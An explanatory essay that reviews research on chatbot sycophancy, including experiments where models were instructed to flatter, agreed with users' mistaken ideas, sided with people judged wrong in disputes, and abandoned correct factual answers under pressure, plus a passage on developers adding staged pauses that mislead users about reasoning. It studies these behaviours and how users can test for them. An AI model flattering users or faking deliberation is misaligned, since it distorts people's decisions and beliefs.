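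The researchers made people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. Their software requested the answer at once, held it back for the set time and then displayed it at the same speed for everybody, so the delay was unrelated to the quality of the answer. While they waited, people saw only a pulsing cursor, with no message suggesting that the model was thinking. At the end, they rated the replies as a whole on seven-point scales.

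| Wait | Noticed a delay | Thoughtfulness | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 27% | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 66% | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 6.11 | not reliably different from either |

People who waited two seconds found the replies less thoughtful than people who waited longer did, and less useful than people who waited nine seconds did. The differences were modest, about a third of a point for thoughtfulness and a quarter of a point for usefulness. Delay did not reliably change how much people said they trusted the information, and they sent about as many messages and copied as much text however long they waited.

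The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. A few became frustrated or suspected a technical fault, especially after the longest waits.

The results have two limits. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the fastest group but 4 seconds in the slowest, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each group. The advisory tasks also concerned other people's problems, so participants had no plan of their own for the chatbot to agree with. The experiment therefore can't show whether a slow "your plan is sound" is more convincing than a fast one.

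With that caution, a pause made GPT-4o's replies seem more considered, whereas it makes a friend's compliment seem less sincere. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since weighing up two jobs takes more thought than saying whether one liked a film. Users may also be slower to suspect a chatbot of hiding an opinion, and so assume that it paused to think.

That explanation was wrong in this experiment, because the answer was often ready while the cursor was still pulsing. If the baker treated a slow reply as twice as likely to come from a discriminating source, her confidence would rise from 72.5% to 77% entirely because of a timer.

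A longer wait can reflect more work on the problem, since some products let users choose a slower mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. But the baker can't tell that wait from one caused by a busy server or added on purpose. A developer can add a pause with a line of code, without the practice a flatterer needs to control his own. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might slow some replies deliberately because very fast ones seem shallow, though they also warn that a staged pause can deceive people about how much reasoning the model has done. *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, NYU Tandon's summary of the study, adds that people may trust slower systems too much.

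## How well do users judge a chatbot's agreement?

In the delay experiment, people rated slower replies as more thoughtful but copied no more text from them. What people think of a chatbot evidently doesn't always match what they do with its answers. This complicates research on sycophancy, because some researchers ask users whether they noticed a chatbot agreeing too readily, some ask how much they trust it, and some record how they use its advice.

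### Noticing, trusting and relying

The baker notices sycophancy if she realizes that the chatbot would have praised a bad plan too. Noticing it is separate from trusting the chatbot or relying on it. She might notice the flattery and sign anyway because she has nobody else to ask. She might also say she distrusts chatbots, yet finish the conversation more confident in her plan.

A trust rating of six out of seven can't by itself show that a user trusts a sycophantic chatbot too much, because nobody knows what chance of being right a six stands for. Even a percentage would be hard to judge, because the accuracy of a chatbot's verdicts depends partly on who is asking. In the running example, the indiscriminate source's approvals are correct 63% of the time among people like the baker. Among experienced bakers whose plans are good 90% of the time, its approvals would be correct 91% of the time.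 An experienced baker who was 91% confident after such an approval would be perfectly calibrated, even though the approval had raised the chance that her plan was good by only one percentage point.

To show poor calibration, researchers need at least two chatbots that differ in reliability. They can then check whether people trust the more reliable one more and follow its advice more often.

### An experiment with beginners

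Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured noticing, trust and reliance in the same people. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs to repair, one that predicted who earned a high income and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as a failure to shuffle the data before splitting it. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one and a low-sycophancy chatbot for the other. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot was paired with which program.

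Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before each task, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, which gave the chatbots something to agree or disagree with. A separate model, which could see the solutions, worked out what the student had misunderstood and passed this on to the chatbot. The researchers instructed the high-sycophancy chatbot to be sycophantic. They gave the other chatbot no extra instructions, so it tended to correct the misunderstanding.

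The researchers scored each repair from 0% (no better than the faulty program) to 100% (as good as their own solution). Students averaged 49% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 5% with the high-sycophancy one, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. A quiz before and after each task showed that the low-sycophancy chatbot shifted students' mistaken beliefs towards the truth, while the high-sycophancy one had no reliable effect on them.

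Students put mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often, and relied on their advice about equally often. But the researchers classed 47% of students' working time with the high-sycophancy chatbot as over-reliance, compared with 3% with the low-sycophancy one. Part of this gap arises because they counted over-reliance only when a student acted on a mistaken idea that the chatbot had confirmed, and the low-sycophancy chatbot confirmed far fewer. The similar overall reliance is better evidence that students' trust was poorly calibrated, since students who could tell which chatbot was less reliable should have followed it less.

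Students also rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, despite the difference in reliability. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any difference, without hinting that there was one. Twelve had noticed none. Five mentioned something unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. Seven described a relevant difference, for example that one chatbot had simply confirmed their ideas. The paper's figure of 71% is the share who missed the sycophancy, which includes both the twelve who noticed no difference and the five who noticed an unrelated one. With so few participants, the true share who would notice the sycophancy could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 49%.

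Some students noticed that one chatbot had been less useful but blamed themselves. One thought it had done worse because the questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it for any. The baker might likewise conclude that the chatbot raised no objections because she had explained her plan so well.

Two of the seven students who described the sycophancy had still over-relied on the chatbot. One of them said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Another student trusted the low-sycophancy chatbot too little. When it correctly said that the program was overfitting (fitting its training examples so closely that it did badly on new ones), the student dismissed the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for making it.

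Frequent chatbot users were no more likely than others to notice the sycophancy, but it reduced the accuracy of their beliefs less. They may have had habits, such as asking for alternatives, that protected them whether or not they suspected sycophancy.

The sycophancy was easier for an outside observer to see. An annotator with expertise in machine learning compared the two chatbots' replies to the same mistaken questions, and judged the high-sycophancy reply more validating 77% of the time and the other reply more validating 3% of the time. The difference was similar, 63% against 3%, when the questions contained no mistake. This suggests that the high-sycophancy chatbot had a recognizable style even when there was no mistake to agree with, though GPT-4o's judgments on a larger set of these questions showed no reliable difference. The students used the chatbots in different tasks, so they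 never saw two replies to the same question. One said afterwards that being stuck on a problem had left no attention for how the chatbot was behaving.

### When praise makes agreement look false

The two chatbots in that experiment differed mainly in whether they agreed, but Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars for about six minutes on average with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Every chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two then argued only for the side the person had taken, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other avoided praise and emotion.

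Afterwards people rated how authentic the chatbot had seemed. They answered questions about whether its replies seemed artificial or insincere and whether it was "pretending something just to please its users". The table gives the average ratings out of seven, where higher means more authentic.

| Tone | Agreed with the user | Presented both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
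| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one seem more authentic. These effects nearly cancelled out, so agreement made no difference on average. The interaction between agreement and compliments was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.033).

Twenty-six of the people who talked to the chatbot that agreed and paid compliments wrote sceptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". That is nearly half of them if the four groups were equal in size. The researchers had instructed the neutral, agreeing chatbot to support whatever the person thought. One person who talked to it noticed the agreement but credited their own arguments: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

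Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowered trust when it came with praise and raised it when the tone was neutral. This is an indirect effect, calculated from how agreement changed the chatbot's perceived authenticity and how much more people trusted chatbots they found authentic. People also felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot agreed with them, and compliments made it seem more like a social companion. Both reactions went with higher trust, so a gushing chatbot could lose some trust by seeming fake and regain it by being pleasant.

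Every chatbot started with both sides of the argument, so people could see the agreeing ones change position, but few seem to have found the change striking. When people rated how far the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, they gave the agreeing chatbots an average of 4.58 out of 7 and the even-handed ones 4.01.

Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who started with a clear view, 73% of those who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who talked to the neutral, even-handed one. Sun and Wang treat this comparison as exploratory, but if the pattern is real, the chatbot that seemed most authentic also entrenched people's opinions the most.

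### Trust and influence in personal disputes

Cheng and colleagues found that models often sided with Reddit users in disputes where other readers had judged those users to be in the wrong. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read one reply that either defended or criticized them. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either defended or criticized them.

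People who heard that they were right rated themselves as more in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by as much as 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot apologized or admitted some fault, compared with 75% of those who had talked with the critical one. These letters are the closest the experiments came to measuring reliance, but they were an exploratory measure and are weak evidence of what people did afterward.

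In the live conversations and one of the experiments with imagined disputes, people rated their trust in the sycophantic chatbot's competence and integrity 6% to 9% higher. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

The remaining experiment shows why such ratings are a poor guide to a reply's influence. Cheng and colleagues told some of its 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less and thought the advice was worse, but the agreement increased their belief that they were right by about as much as it did for the others. People who say they are skeptical of what chatbots tell them may therefore be encouraged as easily as people who aren't.

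In the imagined disputes, people put more trust in replies that contradicted the Reddit verdicts, so their trust was misplaced if those verdicts were right. The live conversations are harder to interpret. Nobody had established who was right in these real conflicts, and the researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat every user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic chatbot defended everybody just as indiscriminately, so a well-calibrated user would have ignored both verdicts. Users' preference for the sycophantic chatbot therefore shows that people enjoy support, but not that they passed over a better adviser.

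*AI Chatbots and Trust*, an April 2026 post on the blog Schneier on Security, repeats a report that participants in this research "couldn't tell the difference between sycophantic and objective responses" and found both equally neutral. The evidence for this is thin. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to search participants' written reflections for remarks that the chatbot was objective, fair or unbiased. It found them in 7% of reflections on the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of reflections on the critical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

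More than nine people in ten made no such remark, so the count is weak evidence of how neutral the replies felt to most of them. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory. Each person also saw only one kind of reply and had nothing to compare it with, and the replies labeled objective in the blog post took the other side. The count does show that some people spontaneously praised the fairness of a chatbot that had been instructed to defend them.

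Seeing an adviser as objective may make its agreement more persuasive. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. But these people may have called the adviser objective because they had already accepted its advice.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, but they mention that people often read neutral replies as approval. If the baker asks for help with a plan and the chatbot only drafts a timetable for the opening, she may take that as agreement even though it has given no opinion.

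### More accurate but less trusted

A chatbot that always criticizes is a poor test of whether people value accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain used a fairer comparison, with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one, which they called "objective", to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate and change its mind only for a good reason. They left another with its default behaviour and instructed the other two to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

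They first tested the four versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions and argued for a different answer. Another test measured how often the model sided with a view the user had expressed. The table shows the results for three of the versions and how people later rated those versions.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Agreed with user's stated view | Trust, compared with default |
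| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 82% | 55% | Lower |
| Default | 60% | 72% | n/a |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 90% | No significant difference |

Each human participant used one version of the chatbot. In one study, 200 people discussed whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people each wrote two complaint emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from the chatbot.

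People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the default. The strongly sycophantic version gave way on nearly every factual question in the pressure test, but users did not trust it detectably less. They had little chance to discover this weakness, because whether governments should ban single-use plastics is partly a question of values, and a user who was never wrong about a fact would not see the chatbot accept an error. The lower trust in the objective version is more worrying, because that version was the most likely to correct a user who needed it. Some users may have rated it as less trustworthy because they found it disrespectful.

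Although people rated some versions lower, there were no large differences between versions in what people thought or wrote. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. However, people who talked to the objective version were more likely than those who talked to the default to become less confident, which may be an improvement for anyone who began too sure.

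GPT-5.6-Sol graded the final emails without being told which version had given the feedback, and their quality did not differ significantly either. People expanded their drafts more after feedback from the objective version than from the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra text did not reliably raise the grades. In the debugging experiment, by contrast, sycophancy eliminated nearly all of the students' progress. One likely reason for the difference is that the students held mistaken ideas for the chatbot to confirm. A person complaining about headphones may have no such ideas, and even an agreeable chatbot can suggest a clearer opening sentence.

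Evidence about opinions is also mixed. Rathje and colleagues, cited by Naveed and Fain, found that political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Neither Naveed and Fain nor Sun and Wang found a clear overall effect on opinions. The topics may explain some of this difference, since people probably care more about divisive political questions than about self-driving cars. The results also depend on what researchers measure. If agreement mostly makes people surer of what they already think, it will show up more readily in measures of extremity and certainty than in a count of changed minds. For the baker, who was inclined towards the second shop from the start, greater certainty is a more important risk than a changed mind.

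### Users who do notice

Many people complain about sycophancy without a researcher prompting them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. Some 54,000 users wrote them in the second half of 2025. Through close reading, the researchers identified four ways people said they recognized sycophancy.

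The most obvious sign was stock praise. Users complained of replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect" whatever the question, and some saw the closing offer of further help as another attempt to please. Others could tell that the praise was excessive because they already knew how good their own writing was, or because they had deliberately proposed a bad business idea and the chatbot had supported it. Some compared the reply with a search engine, a book, another company's chatbot or an older version of ChatGPT. Others noticed that the chatbot contradicted itself when they rephrased a question.

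The sample can't show how common such vigilance is. Noshin and colleagues searched for 73 keywords related to sycophancy, so they mostly found people who had something to say about it. Anyone who took the praise at face value had no reason to post about it. Members of a ChatGPT forum probably also pay closer attention to its behavior than the average user.

The researchers also didn't check whether the users were right. The signs users noticed can have other causes. A chatbot may end every reply with an offer of help, even when it disagrees with the user, and it may contradict itself because its answers vary at random. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later ones as too agreeable, although OpenAI withdrew an April update for being sycophantic. The user may have meant a different version from that month. Complaints like these show what makes people suspicious,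 but not how often they are right.

Users who notice a chatbot's tendency to agree may not want less agreement. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation on purpose. Someone who wants comfort can value a kind reply without treating it as evidence that they are right, though this may be hard to do.

Some experiments also found that people can tell chatbots apart when asked specific enough questions. Students in the debugging experiment rated both chatbots similarly for helpfulness, but said the low-sycophancy one did more to help them consider alternative ideas. They also felt more engaged with it and thought they improved the program more with it. So they noticed part of the difference, though most did not connect it with agreement.

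Specific questions can create suspicion as well as reveal it. Sun and Wang's questionnaire asked people whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please them, so anyone who read that question before writing a comment already had the idea in mind. Critics of lie-detection experiments have raised the same objection.

People who know that chatbots can be sycophantic may still fail to notice a particular case. When Bo and colleagues asked the students about chatbots they used in everyday life, twelve described ones that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree. Eight of those twelve had not identified the sycophantic chatbot they had just used. One student who had identified it said that wrong information is easy to recognize in a familiar subject but had been hard to recognize in the debugging tasks. People tend to ask for advice on subjects they don't know well, so the baker will probably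 find flattery hardest to recognize in the subjects where she most needs to recognize it.

### Which signs, and how accurate?

Users react most clearly to praise. It comes up in the Reddit complaints and in the comments on Sun and Wang's complimentary chatbot. Some of Bo and colleagues' students said an upbeat tone made them doubt an answer, although two others found it encouraging. But developers can easily remove the praise, and Sun and Wang's results suggest that people would then find the agreement more authentic. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies were also about as persuasive in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm and friendly one.

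People also react to changes of position and to a lack of criticism or alternatives. The lack of alternatives may be the more useful sign. In the live conversations about personal conflicts, the sycophantic chatbot suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical one did. The researchers had told each chatbot which side to take, so the difference may be smaller between ordinary models. The baker could at least check whether a reply mentions anything that might go wrong with the shop, and whether those risks are specific to her plan.

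None of these studies measured accuracy the way Bond and DePaulo's pooled studies did. The seven students out of 24 who described the sycophancy can't be compared with the 54% accuracy rate in those studies, because there is no guessing rate for the students. Some might have called one chatbot more agreeable even if the two had been identical. In a comparable experiment, researchers would show people single replies from chatbots of known reliability, ask whether each chatbot would have said the same to a user who was wrong, and report hits and false alarms separately.

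Sun and Wang's ratings allow a rough estimate of how often an observer could correctly guess which kind of chatbot a person had met, on the same bell-curve assumption as for the signs of lying. Using people's ratings of how far the chatbot had shifted towards their opinion, the observer would be right about 56% to 58% of the time. (The published averages and significance tests imply slightly different figures.) If the observer instead took lower authenticity ratings as a sign of sycophancy, they would be right about 57% of the time for complimentary chatbots and 45% for neutral ones, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

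These figures are close to those for judging people, although Sun and Wang's participants had several minutes of conversation and most participants who judged people had less than a minute of speech. Judgments this accurate would help the baker just as little. Suppose she judged the indiscriminate source as accurately as Sun and Wang's participants judged the agreeing chatbot, and the discriminating source as accurately as they judged the even-handed one. If a reply full of compliments seemed authentic to her, her confidence in the plan should rise from 72.5% to about 74%. If a plainly worded reply seemed authentic, it should fall to about 71%.

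## Can a user test agreement by asking the question differently?

The baker can learn little from a single reply about whether the chatbot would have praised a bad plan. But she can ask another question and compare the two answers, which most judges in the lie-detection experiments could not do. Psychologists have tried this method on people who lie about their opinions.

### Asking people to argue against themselves

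In a devil's advocate interview, the interviewer asks someone for every reason behind their stated opinion, then asks them to imagine holding the opposite view and give every reason for that. The baker would ask the merchant why her second shop will succeed, and then why it might fail. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, calls this the only interview protocol designed to separate true opinions from false ones.

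*Outsmarting the Liars*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, explains that people think more, and more deeply, about reasons for their beliefs than about reasons against them, so an honest person should argue the stated side better. Someone who is feigning the opinion can answer the second question with what they really think, which should help that answer, but liars usually prepare for the first question. They also try to make their answers match, because they think inconsistency looks dishonest. The sign of a feigned opinion is therefore two answers of about the same quality.

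Sharon Leal and colleagues introduced the method in *Detecting true and false opinions* (2010). They interviewed seventeen people, some honest and some lying, about issues they felt strongly about. Honest people gave longer answers to the first question than to the second, while liars' answers did not differ in length. From this pattern, the researchers correctly classified 75% of the truth tellers and 78% of the liars. With seventeen people, those rates fit six out of eight and seven out of nine, so one more mistake would have lowered either by more than ten points. In a second experiment, 25 observers found honest people's first answers more plausible and personal than their second ones, but saw no clear difference between the liars' two.

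Larger experiments have found the same pattern in the quality of answers, but not in their length. Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2023), in *Combining the Devil's Advocate Approach and Verifiability Approach to Assess Veracity*, interviewed 150 people. From the first answer to the second, quality fell more among honest people than among liars, by 0.51 standard deviations for plausibility, 0.48 for clarity and 0.38 for how personal the answer sounded. Length fell more among liars, which is the opposite of the pattern behind the 75% and 78%, so those rates are a poor guide to how well the method works.

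The wording of the second question may also matter. In *All mouth and trousers?* (2023), 110 people discussed protest actions. As expected, honest people argued their stated view better than the opposite one, but liars did not argue the opposite view better. The researchers suspect they had oversimplified the devil's advocate question.

In the most recent experiment, with 171 people, Leal, Vrij and colleagues found larger differences, of 0.72 standard deviations for eloquence and 0.96 for passion (*Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, 2026). They also expected honest people's reasons to be less predictable, but found no reliable difference between the two groups' gaps. Half of the participants had first watched an actor argue for the opinion they were about to defend. The difference in eloquence was 0.97 among these people, compared with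 a statistically insignificant 0.43 among the rest.

CREST says the differences are large enough to notice with the naked eye. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for signs of lying, an observer could classify about 64% of people correctly with a difference of 0.72, and about 68% with a difference of 0.96. Both rates are clearly better than 54%, but if the baker were right 64% of the time, judging the merchant sincere would raise her confidence in the plan only from 72.5% to 76%.

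The method looks promising for text. In the 2026 experiment, raters judged eloquence from both transcripts and video, and the ratings of honest people and liars differed more for the transcripts.

### Why the interview doesn't work on a chatbot

The method works only if the speaker has rehearsed one side more than the other, so the researchers chose topics on which each participant had an extreme opinion. A language model has learned from text on all sides of most questions and can argue either side fluently. In the interview, two equally good answers count as a sign of lying, so nearly every chatbot would look like a liar, whether or not its agreement was informative. The cue would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and would barely help a user tell informative agreement from uninformative agreement.

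The baker may still learn something from the second question, because the chatbot might mention a cost she has forgotten. But it will probably find objections to any plan if she asks for them, so she learns nothing from the mere fact that it raised some. She would have to check whether they are serious.

A chatbot in a fresh conversation usually has no record of earlier ones, so a user can test its agreement in a way that would be hard to do with a person. If the baker told the merchant on Monday that she expected the shop to succeed and on Tuesday that she expected it to fail, he would remember what she had said on Monday. With a chatbot, she can start a new conversation each time and compare how it answers when she keeps her view to herself, attributes it to someone else or claims to hold the opposite view.

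### Leaving the opinion out

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested how the form of a message affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, which varied in whether they affirmed or denied the claim, how certain they sounded and whether they attributed the opinion to "I" or "the user". They gave the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models grade the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

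Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the scale. Statements that began "I am convinced" got the most sycophantic replies, followed by those that began "I believe" and then by plain assertions. Changing "I" to "the user" reduced sycophancy only a little.

The researchers also had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model received only the question. The baker could do the same by describing the shop in a new conversation and asking whether it will cover its costs within a year, without saying what she expects or that the plan is hers.

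These scores probably exaggerate the benefit. The graders looked for signs such as excessive agreement and reluctance to disagree, and a neutral question gives a model no opinion to agree or disagree with. The topics also had no clear right answers, so the experiment can't show that the replies to questions were more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary, which advises users to ask questions instead of stating beliefs, adds that the prompts were artificial and each conversation had only one turn.

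Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, did measure accuracy. They gave 14 models with downloadable weights about 42,000 factual questions, each with a short, checkable answer. The models answered every question once without a user's opinion, and again after the user had suggested a right or a wrong answer. The table gives the average rates across topics.

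| User's suggestion | Model right without it, wrong with it | Model wrong without it, right with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 4.5% | 52.8% |
| Wrong answer | 19.5% | 9.6% |

Each percentage is a share of the questions that the model had first answered correctly (middle column) or incorrectly (last column). Models corrected about half of their mistakes after a right suggestion and changed about a fifth of their right answers to wrong ones after a wrong suggestion. Larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user had endorsed a wrong answer.

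So a user who is probably right can get a more accurate answer by stating her opinion. But she can't then treat the answer as confirmation, because part of its accuracy came from that opinion. If she wants to know whether she is right, she should leave her opinion out of the question.

It also helps to ask a question with many possible answers, because a user who is wrong will then agree with the model only if both make the same mistake. The models in this experiment were right about 57% of the time when no answer was suggested to them. If one in five of the model's errors matched the mistaken user's answer (an invented figure), the model would agree with 57% of the users who are right and about 9% of those who are wrong, a likelihood ratio of more than 6. A yes-or-no question lacks this advantage because it has only one wrong answer. The baker would therefore do better to ask how many months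 the shop will need to cover its costs than whether it will do so within a year.

### Giving the opinion to someone else

Users sometimes try to get an honest answer by attributing their view to somebody else. This has mixed results, partly because a chatbot may defer to the other person too. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that opinions stated in the first person produced more sycophancy than the same opinions in the third person. But of the 21 wordings that Seo and colleagues tried, "An expert in this area said the answer is X" was one of the most misleading, lowering accuracy by 16 percentage points when X was wrong. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT did less harm.

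The worst wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Seo and colleagues note that this wording may change the task, since the model may respond as if it were continuing a story in which it has already agreed. The same could happen if the baker spends an hour working on "our plan" with the chatbot before asking for its verdict.

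Claiming to be an expert, warning the model not to disappoint and saying that one will evaluate the answer each changed accuracy by no more than two points compared with the alternatives. Sounding unsure, however, reduced the influence of the user's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong.

Mentioning an answer may be enough to influence the model, whoever is supposed to believe it. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from the effect of the answer the user named. For short factual answers, the named answer accounted for almost all of the effect. Questions in *Ask Don't Tell* also named a claim and still had low scores, but those scores measured sycophancy on matters of opinion, not whether the model got a fact right. On factual matters, at least, it is safer to leave the answer out than to attribute it to a friend.

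Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test for a different reason. The question doesn't suggest an answer, but *Not One Belief* cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking it made models change their answers and become less accurate overall. If the baker's chatbot backs down when she asks this, she learns that it backs down easily, but not which of its answers to believe.

### The reversal test

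A neutral question gives the baker a less biased answer, but it doesn't tell her how much her opinion would have changed that answer. To find out, she can put the same question to the chatbot with the opposite view stated. In one conversation she describes the plan and says that she expects the shop to cover its costs within a year. In a fresh one she gives the same description and says that she expects it not to. (Some of the Reddit users described earlier tried informal versions of this.)

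The two kinds of source in the running example should respond differently. The discriminating source agrees with 90% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong, while the indiscriminate source agrees with 95% and 85%. The baker is right in only one of the two conversations, the first if the plan is good and the second if it is bad.

Suppose the chatbot agrees that the plan will work and then rejects the claim that it won't. If the plan is good, the discriminating source gives this pair of answers 72% of the time (0.90 × 0.80), and the indiscriminate source 14.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.15). If the plan is bad, the figures are 2% (0.20 × 0.10) and 4.25% (0.85 × 0.05). She gives each kind of source an even chance, so she averages them:

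likelihood ratio = (72% + 14.25%) / (2% + 4.25%) = 13.8

She started out 60% sure, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 13.8 gives odds of 20.7 to 1, or about 95%. The table shows all four possible results.

| First claim: shop will cover its costs | Second claim: it won't | Chance if plan is good | Chance if plan is bad | Confidence in plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees | Rejects | 43.1% | 3.1% | 95% |
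| Agrees | Agrees | 49.4% | 49.4% | 60% |
| Rejects | Agrees | 3.1% | 43.1% | 10% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 4.4% | 4.4% | 60% |

If the chatbot agrees with both claims, her confidence goes back to 60%. The second agreement cancels the first, which had raised her confidence to 72.5%, so the two answers together are not evidence against the plan. The chance that the chatbot is discriminating falls to 18%. If it agrees with the first claim and rejects the second, that chance rises to 81%.

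A baker who has already heard the chatbot agree once should expect it to agree with the opposite claim about 65% of the time and reject it about 35% of the time. So the test will usually leave her less confident. But when the chatbot rejects the opposite claim, her confidence rises above the 80% she needs to sign the lease, which she couldn't have reached through any realistic reading of the merchant's face and voice.

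### What can spoil the test

The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent once we know whether the plan is good and which kind of source she has. This overstates how much the test shows, because both answers come from the same model. If the model is wrong about rents in her town, it will probably make the same mistake in both conversations. If the answers are independent, the discriminating source backs a bad plan both times in only 2% of cases. If its errors coincide as often as its agreement rates allow, it does so in 10%. With that much overlap in both kinds of source, passing the test would raise her confidence to about 90% instead of 95%.

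The calculation also assumes that a chatbot is as ready to agree with a pessimist as with an optimist. Some chatbots may tend to encourage people. Such a chatbot would tell a hopeful baker that her plan is sound and a worried one that she is being too hard on herself, so it would pass the test whatever the plan. If more than about one source in six behaved like this, a pass would leave her below 80%. She can check by changing the facts instead of her opinion. If she triples the rent in her description and the chatbot still calls the plan sound, its encouragement is not evidence that the plan is good.

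Stored memory could cause a false pass too. Many chatbots keep notes on their users, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that context from interactions often makes models more sycophantic. If the notes record that the baker has dreamed of a second shop for years, the chatbot may guess what she wants to hear even when she claims to expect failure. It would then agree with the hopeful version and reject the gloomy one because both answers please her. She should switch memory off, if the product allows it, and describe the plan as somebody else's in both conversations.

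The two claims must also be exact opposites. A plan can be both sound and risky, so a chatbot that agrees with each description hasn't contradicted itself.

Exact opposites are hardest to write for personal disputes, where the natural test is to tell the story from the other person's side. Models would probably fail it often. In the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues collected, models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. If the same models had been given the other person's account and sided with that person in 90% of those cases, they would have told both people they were right in at least 41% of them (51 + 90 − 100). But two people describing a quarrel seldom mention the same facts, so a model that supports both may be responding reasonably to two different stories, especially if one person wrote both and made the other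 side sound weak.

### When a change of answer is justified

A chatbot can also change its answer for a good reason. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which nobody would call sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes calling a reply sycophantic only if the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply shifts towards that cue, and doing so damages the model's independent judgement or its willingness to correct the user.

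*BASIL* argues that a user's belief can be evidence. It separates the two kinds of change by comparing a model's shift with the shift that Bayes' rule would justify. Suppose an adviser reads the baker's figures and gives the plan a 50% chance of being good. The adviser also knows from experience that bakers are confident about 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. The baker's confidence is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad, so it should raise the adviser's estimate to 60%. An adviser who jumped to 95% would be giving the baker's opinion far too much weight.

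If she had said that she expected the shop to fail, the same adviser's estimate should have dropped to 20%, because bakers doubt only 10% of good plans but 40% of bad ones. So a rational adviser could fail the reversal test without flattering anyone, by telling a hopeful baker that her plan will probably work and a gloomy one that it probably won't.

The baker should still go back to 60%, because the adviser found the figures evenly balanced and only the baker's opinion tipped the answer either way.

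*Pander Score* avoids this complication by testing models on questions about the world where users are unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks. The baker can't do that, because she knows her street better than the chatbot does. But she can state what she knows as facts in both versions, such as how many people walk past the shop each morning and what the previous tenant earned. Then the messages differ only in what she says she expects, so if the verdict changes, her stated expectation is the most likely reason.

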